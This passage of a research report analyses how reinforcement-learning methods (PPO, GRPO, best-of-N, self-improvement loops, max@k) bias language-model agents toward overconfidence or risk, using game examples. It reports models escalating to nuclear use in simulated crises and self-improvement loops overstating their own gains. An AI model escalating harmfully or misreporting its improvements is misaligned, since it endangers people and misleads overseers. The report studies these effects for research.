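In the main experiment, the agent played a stag hunt against a partner whose probability of hunting stag kept changing at random. With β = 1, the agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time, compared with 63% to 75% for PPO without the damping. With β = −1, which enlarges the changes after hunting stag, it hunted stag only about 10% of the time. The partner did not learn, so the experiment does not test whether two learners can sustain cooperation.

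The paper uses a positive β to mean risk aversion in its theory, but in this experiment it labels β = 1 "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse". The 10% figure is therefore not evidence about agents that dislike variable rewards. More relevant is a smaller test in the appendix, where a positive β again means risk aversion. With 40% noise in the partner's behaviour, the risk-averse agents' probability of hunting stag dropped to about 0.5, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 0.9, which agrees with the calculation.

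### Caution that helps with unreliable partners

Risk aversion may still be worth its cost if partners often behave unexpectedly. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use a compromise between average payoffs and maximin. The agent imagines that the other player might depart from its usual behaviour in a harmful way, but gives less weight to larger departures. In one version, the value of a strategy with payoff u is

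−(1/θ) · ln( average of e^(−θu) )

where the average runs over the other player's moves and θ sets the degree of caution. When θ is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As θ grows, it approaches the lowest possible payoff.

For example, suppose a partner hunts stag 80% of the time. An agent that considers only average payoffs would always hunt stag. With θ = 1, the agent does best by this measure if it hunts stag only about 35% of the time, because dividing its choices between stag and hare protects it against either of the partner's moves. This calculation leaves out a term that Gonzales and colleagues add to keep the agent's choices slightly random.

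Their method treats caution about other players separately from caution about the environment. They argue that the two risks differ because other players change their strategies over time, while the environment's randomness stays the same.

They first tested the method in a stag hunt on a small grid, with the same payoffs as above. Pairs of less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. (The paper's risk parameter runs in opposite directions in its formula and its experiments, so these labels follow its description of the agents' behaviour.)

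The researchers then made one partner repeat a fixed move in some steps. The more risk-averse agents kept a larger share of their original return, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. But hare hunters have little to lose from an unreliable partner. A pair of stag hunters could lose almost two thirds of its return and still earn more than a pair of hare hunters.

Caution had a clearer benefit in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and divide the work of making soup. With reliable partners, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents earned similar returns, so the risk-averse agents, unlike the hare hunters, did not give up a better outcome by being cautious. When the partner repeated a fixed move in 30% of steps, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral and less risk-averse agents kept less than 40%.

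Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that had not trained together. Moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as partners trained with a method that computes Nash equilibria. This compares the two cooks within a pair, so it does not show that the pair made more soup. Neither cook in Overcooked has a reason to attack the other, so these results concern unreliable partners rather than hostile ones.

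### The three cautions in the three games

The table compares how each form of caution affects play in a single round. The entries for risk aversion use a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Caution | Chicken | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about one's own estimates | Favours the more familiar action, which is Hawk if the data are mostly fights | Favours the more familiar action, often hare after an early failed hunt | Favours the more familiar action, but the agent defects once it has tried both often enough |
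| Risk aversion | Chance of a clash in the mixed equilibrium falls from 0.25 to 0.16 | Trust needed to cooperate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 | No effect, and the agent defects |
| Expecting the worst | The agent plays Dove | The agent hunts hare | The agent defects |

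## Language-model agents trained by policy gradients

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, which take no maximum over estimated values, so maximization bias does not directly apply. Upward errors can still arise, for example when a designer rescales the rewards, keeps the best-scoring of many answers, or adds learned Q-values to an agent. Language models have escalated readily in simulated nuclear crises, but the simulations did not measure whether the models overvalued escalation.

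### An update without a maximum

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

After each attempt, a policy gradient compares the reward with a *baseline*, such as the average of past rewards, and makes the actions taken more or less likely accordingly. Suppose an agent in Chicken plays Hawk with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and learns by adjusting the number x. If a round pays R, the baseline is b and the learning rate is α, then x changes by

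- α · (1 − p) · (R − b) after Hawk, and
- −α · p · (R − b) after Dove.

The agent plays Hawk with probability p and Dove with probability 1 − p, so the average change in x is

α · p · (1 − p) · { [q(Hawk) − b] − [q(Dove) − b] } = α · p · (1 − p) · { q(Hawk) − q(Dove) }

and the baseline cancels. If the rival fights in 60% of rounds, Hawk is worth 1.6 and Dove 1.8. With p = 0.5, x falls by 0.05α per round on average, whether the baseline is a sensible 1.7 or an absurd 10. The bad baseline only adds noise. A single change has a standard deviation of 0.77α with b = 1.7 and 4.2α with b = 10.

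De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Without Critics?* that the cancellation works for any baseline that does not depend on the action. If the baseline were 0.4 too low after Hawk and correct after Dove, Hawk would look 0.2 better than Dove and the agent would learn to fight.

Bad luck can still mislead an agent whose updates are unbiased. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), so at p = 0.01 it is about a twenty-fifth of its size at p = 0.5. An agent that nearly stops choosing Hawk after a few early losses will therefore return to it very slowly even if Hawk is the better action, much as in the hot stove effect.

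### A learned baseline or a group average

PPO, the method that produced the pecking orders described earlier, learns its baseline by training a critic to predict the reward from the text so far. The critic is often a second language model of the same size. PPO also *clips* its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one step.

In the simplest version, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward, and the critic's errors cancel like those of any other baseline. But PPO usually bootstraps as well, replacing part of the final reward with the critic's prediction for the text that includes the new token. In the one-step version, it judges a token by

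r + γ · V(text with the token) − V(text before the token)

where V is the critic's prediction. The first prediction depends on the token, so its errors do not cancel. If the critic overrates texts that contain threats, PPO will reinforce threats. Unlike Q-learning's target, however, this one uses the text that the model actually wrote instead of the best-looking continuation, so nothing in the formula favours errors that are too high.

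TD3 and similar methods train the actor to maximize the critic's output, and Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this leads to overestimation. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) found no language-model training of this kind. The critics it covers are used only to reduce noise.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes tasks with returns between 0 and 1, where a randomly initialized critic could predict values outside that range and destabilize the policy. Starting the critic's predictions at 0.1 prevented a collapse. The paper also suggests that when a crash cuts a run short, a predictable underestimate may be safer than the critic's estimate of how the run would have ended.

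GRPO, now the more common choice, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and judges each by

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct answer then gets a score of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

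The group average includes the answer's own reward, so it depends slightly on the action. In a group of eight, this shrinks the average update by an eighth but does not change its direction. RLOO, a related method, avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards.

According to the survey, GRPO displaced critics because sampling many answers to one prompt takes little compute, while a critic the same size as the policy takes up a lot of memory. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adds that ordinary critics are hard to train reliably and do not consistently improve with size. It proposes a critic that generates written reasoning before it outputs a value estimate.

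### The bias and variance of PPO and GRPO

In November 2026, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measured how closely each method's update points in the truly best direction. For a batch of B attempts, the expected similarity is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the similarity that the method would reach with unlimited data, and ν measures its noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, PPO's similarity is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500 attempts, because more data removes GRPO's noise but not PPO's bias.

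The training runs mostly followed this pattern.

| Task | Small batches | Largest batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 and 16 attempts) | GRPO ahead or level (1,024 and 4,096 attempts) |
| Command-line tasks | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512 attempts) | All within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

At the largest batch sizes, GRPO beat a heavily bootstrapped PPO in 6 of 7 settings, but beat lightly bootstrapped versions in only 6 of 16 comparisons. That fits the idea that bootstrapping from an imperfect critic is the source of the bias. Wei and colleagues measured the directions themselves only in simulated control tasks, and they did only one training run for each setting of the command-line tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues had earlier found that PPO with its critic beat every version without a critic in four of five classic control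 tasks.

The bias in this comparison is an error in the direction of the update, and it can favour any action. It is therefore not evidence that PPO makes a model overestimate its prospects, let alone favour aggressive actions.

### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalization

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can produce errors that consistently go in one direction. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome, so an honest estimate receives the highest average reward.

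In the first experiment, a minimal model answered 10,000 simulated questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO trained the model to give the most extreme answers available, 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table shows the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

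| Method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods predicted about equally well whether an event was more likely than not, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half of a group's answers state 70% while the other half state 90%. When the event happens, the 90% answers get 0.25 more reward than the 70% answers. When it doesn't, they get 1.10 less, so on average they get 0.15 less. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which turns both gaps into 2. The 90% answers then score 2 higher in 70% of groups and 2 lower in 30%, so the division makes them look better by 0.8 on average.

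This is overconfidence in a stated probability, and maximization bias does not contribute to it. The same arithmetic could still favour aggression. Suppose that a fight in Chicken gives Hawk a payoff of −10 instead of 0, that the rival yields in 70% of rounds, and that all the answers in a group face the same move by the rival. Hawk earns 1 more than Dove when the rival yields and 11 less when it fights, so Hawk is worse by 2.6 on average. GRPO scales the two gaps to the same size, so it reinforces Hawk, which beats Dove in most groups.

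Bereket and Leskovec did not test games, and the effect depends on the set-up. With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report, both gaps are already 1, so the division changes nothing important. The distortion should also be much smaller if the rival's move is drawn separately for each answer and the groups are large, because all groups then have about the same spread.

### Choosing the best of many answers

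Designers do take a maximum when they sample N answers and keep the one that a *reward model*, a network trained to predict quality, scores highest. Suppose the answers' true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top answer out of 100 then scores about 3.5 above average, and half of that is error.

The winning answer's true quality is still 1.8 above average, and it would keep rising with N. Plain noise therefore explains why the winning answer is overrated, but not why best-of-N selection can get worse as N grows. That happens when the reward model makes its largest errors on unusual answers, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample.

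Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this with a small Llama model on school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Their remedy, which they call *caution*, applies the idea of a lower confidence bound:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ · prediction error

A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. Its prediction error is small on similar answers and large on unusual ones, so the error serves as a proxy for estimation uncertainty. With this error as a penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

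The penalty helped less on a set of harder reasoning tasks, for which the second network had no training data. Accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty added, and 22.1% when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. Using a reward model can evidently be worse than using none. But typical answers are only as good as the model that writes them, and if a model typically answers a provocation with a threat, selecting typical answers would favour the threat.

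### Keeping the change that measures best

Some systems improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions or code, scoring each change on a small set of tasks, and keeping it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that this method overestimates the benefit of accepted changes even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change lowers performance by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement noise. It is accepted only if the noise exceeds +1 standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the change appears to raise performance by 0.53 on average when it actually lowers it by 1.

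In one experiment, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks, with four rewrites per round, and the results were scored on 600 separate items. After the first round, most rewrites were harmful. When the loop used 16 items to select rewrites, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the separate ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The error lasts because the loop keeps using the same items. A Q-learner that overrates an action can correct its estimate from new payoffs when it takes the action again, but a loop that rechecks an instruction on the same 16 items where it scored well by chance will mostly get the same inflated score. In one test, where a newer Qwen model started from instructions that were already good, the measured gains with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the true changes were −2.2 and 0.

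Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting changes (a Bayesian threshold, significance tests and a second check on half of the items), but none beat keeping whichever version scored better. This may be because the current version's inflated score already makes it hard to replace. Measuring progress on 64 items that the loop never used for selection reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

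### Training for the best of several attempts

Developers often judge a model by its best answer in k attempts, and some also train it for that goal. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) shows how this can favor risk-taking. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 almost every time, while a risky one gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward is about 0.5 for the safe action and 0.25 for the risky one. With two attempts, however, the better of the two rewards averages about 0.5 for two safe tries, 0.44 for two risky tries, and 0.625 for one of each.

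The table shows the same calculation for two of the games used here. The other player fights in 60% of Chicken rounds and hunts hare in 60% of stag hunt rounds.

| Plan for two attempts | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious action twice (Dove or hare) | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Risky action twice (Hawk or stag) | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| One of each | 2.68 | 2.80 |

In a single attempt, Dove has a higher expected payoff than Hawk in Chicken (1.8 against 1.6), and hare has a higher expected payoff than stag in the stag hunt (2 against 1.6). Training for the better of two attempts makes it worthwhile to try the risky action, Hawk or stag, at least once, so agents fight more in Chicken and cooperate more in the stag hunt.

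The agent values these actions correctly for the goal it was given, so it is not overestimating them. The harm comes from using it where a later success cannot undo an earlier failure, as in war. In proof writing, by contrast, a wrong attempt does little harm if the next one is right.

### Language-model agents with learned Q-values

The original bias can return in full when an agent picks actions by their learned values. A language model may have 100,000 tokens to choose from. Under the bound in *QSIM*, the maximum over that many noisy estimates could be up to 4.8 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.2 for two actions. The bias would usually be smaller, since most tokens are clearly wrong at any given position. But nearly all language-model training uses a discount factor of 1, so discounting would not shrink the error as it passes back through a long text.

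Existing methods mostly avoid taking this maximum at every step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists several, including one that computes a single error for the whole answer instead of one per token, and another that learns from several steps of reward at a time. *ArCHer* (2024) estimates values for whole utterances instead of tokens. When trained on a fixed dataset, it can use implicit Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values.

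For example, suppose half of a state's recorded actions have an estimated value of 0 and the other half have an estimated value of 1. The expectile with setting τ is then τ, so τ = 0.5 gives the average, 0.5, and τ = 0.8 gives 0.8. A high τ moves the state's value toward that of its best recorded action if the differences between the estimates are real. If they are noise, a high τ makes the value too high, as a maximum would, but by less.

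*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) applies this method to an agent that operates websites. At each step, a language model that also reads screenshots proposes three actions, and a small network picks the one with the highest learned Q-value. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 82.4% to 88.8% and a small Qwen model's from 38.8% to 55.7%. Picking one of the three at random lowered GPT-4.1's rate to 72.1%, so the learned values were informative.

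The Q-networks were also prone to overestimation. For the two Qwen models, whose records contained more failures, Biré and colleagues lowered τ from 0.8 to 0.7 because a higher setting gave overconfident Q-values and worse results. Giving the small model's Q-network more candidate actions did not help, with success rates of 55.7% for three candidates, 53.9% for five and 54.5% for eight. Biré and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar actions and useless ones such as refreshing the page. Maximization bias would also reduce the benefit of extra candidates, but the differences are too small to separate the explanations. More candidates did improve performance in *Digi-Q* (2025), which uses Q-values to choose among sampled actions while training a device-control agent.

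*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) replaces the numerical value with a written critique. The critic learns to write these critiques partly from its own critiques of later steps. This leaves no number to maximize, but a critique can presumably still be too favourable.

### Nuclear crises

The most striking evidence of aggression in language models comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could depart from what they had announced. The table shows how often each model reached at least a given level of escalation in a game.

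| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and this accidentally caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

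*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found much less nuclear use with a different design. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended one of a few fixed options to a named country. Each model answered every version of each question five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2% for every model.

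The two sets of rates are not comparable. Payne's figures count a whole game as nuclear if a model crossed the nuclear threshold in any turn, and his models faced an opponent that was also escalating. In the benchmark, a model gives one recommendation and nothing happens afterwards.

### Why escalation does not show overvaluation

Escalating often worked in Payne's games, all of which had a winner. Claude escalated steadily in its six games without a deadline and won every one. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in such games and lost all four it played. In its eight games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 always used tactical nuclear weapons and won six. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not be the only cause of this change. A player that wanted to win and judged its chances perfectly could have made the same choices.

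Payne measured GPT-5.2's errors in predicting its opponents' next moves and found that it tended to underestimate how far they would escalate. These errors don't show what the model expected to gain from its own moves.

The benchmark has no payoffs, and Jensen and colleagues stress that its questions have no correct answers. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine or how the training data describes the two countries. The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. Such a model may have no settled preference to explain. Developers disclose too little about training for anyone to trace the answers to a particular method.

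A direct test could adapt the measurement proposed earlier for Gathering to a crisis game with explicit payoffs. Researchers would ask the model how much it expects to earn if it escalates and if it holds back, then check both answers by restarting the game many times from the same point, to see whether it overrates escalation more than restraint. Restarting is easy with language models because researchers only need to feed in the same text again. If the payoff is a win or a loss, 400 games per choice would measure the difference in win rates to within about 7 percentage points.

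A model's stated expectations may be only weakly related to what it does, so the researchers should also tell it the true averages and see whether it escalates less. If the model had a critic in training, they could compare the same results with the critic's predictions after each choice.

To find out whether training causes the error, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the game with different methods. A good first comparison would be GRPO with and without its normalization, in a version of the game where escalation usually brings a small gain but occasionally causes a disaster.
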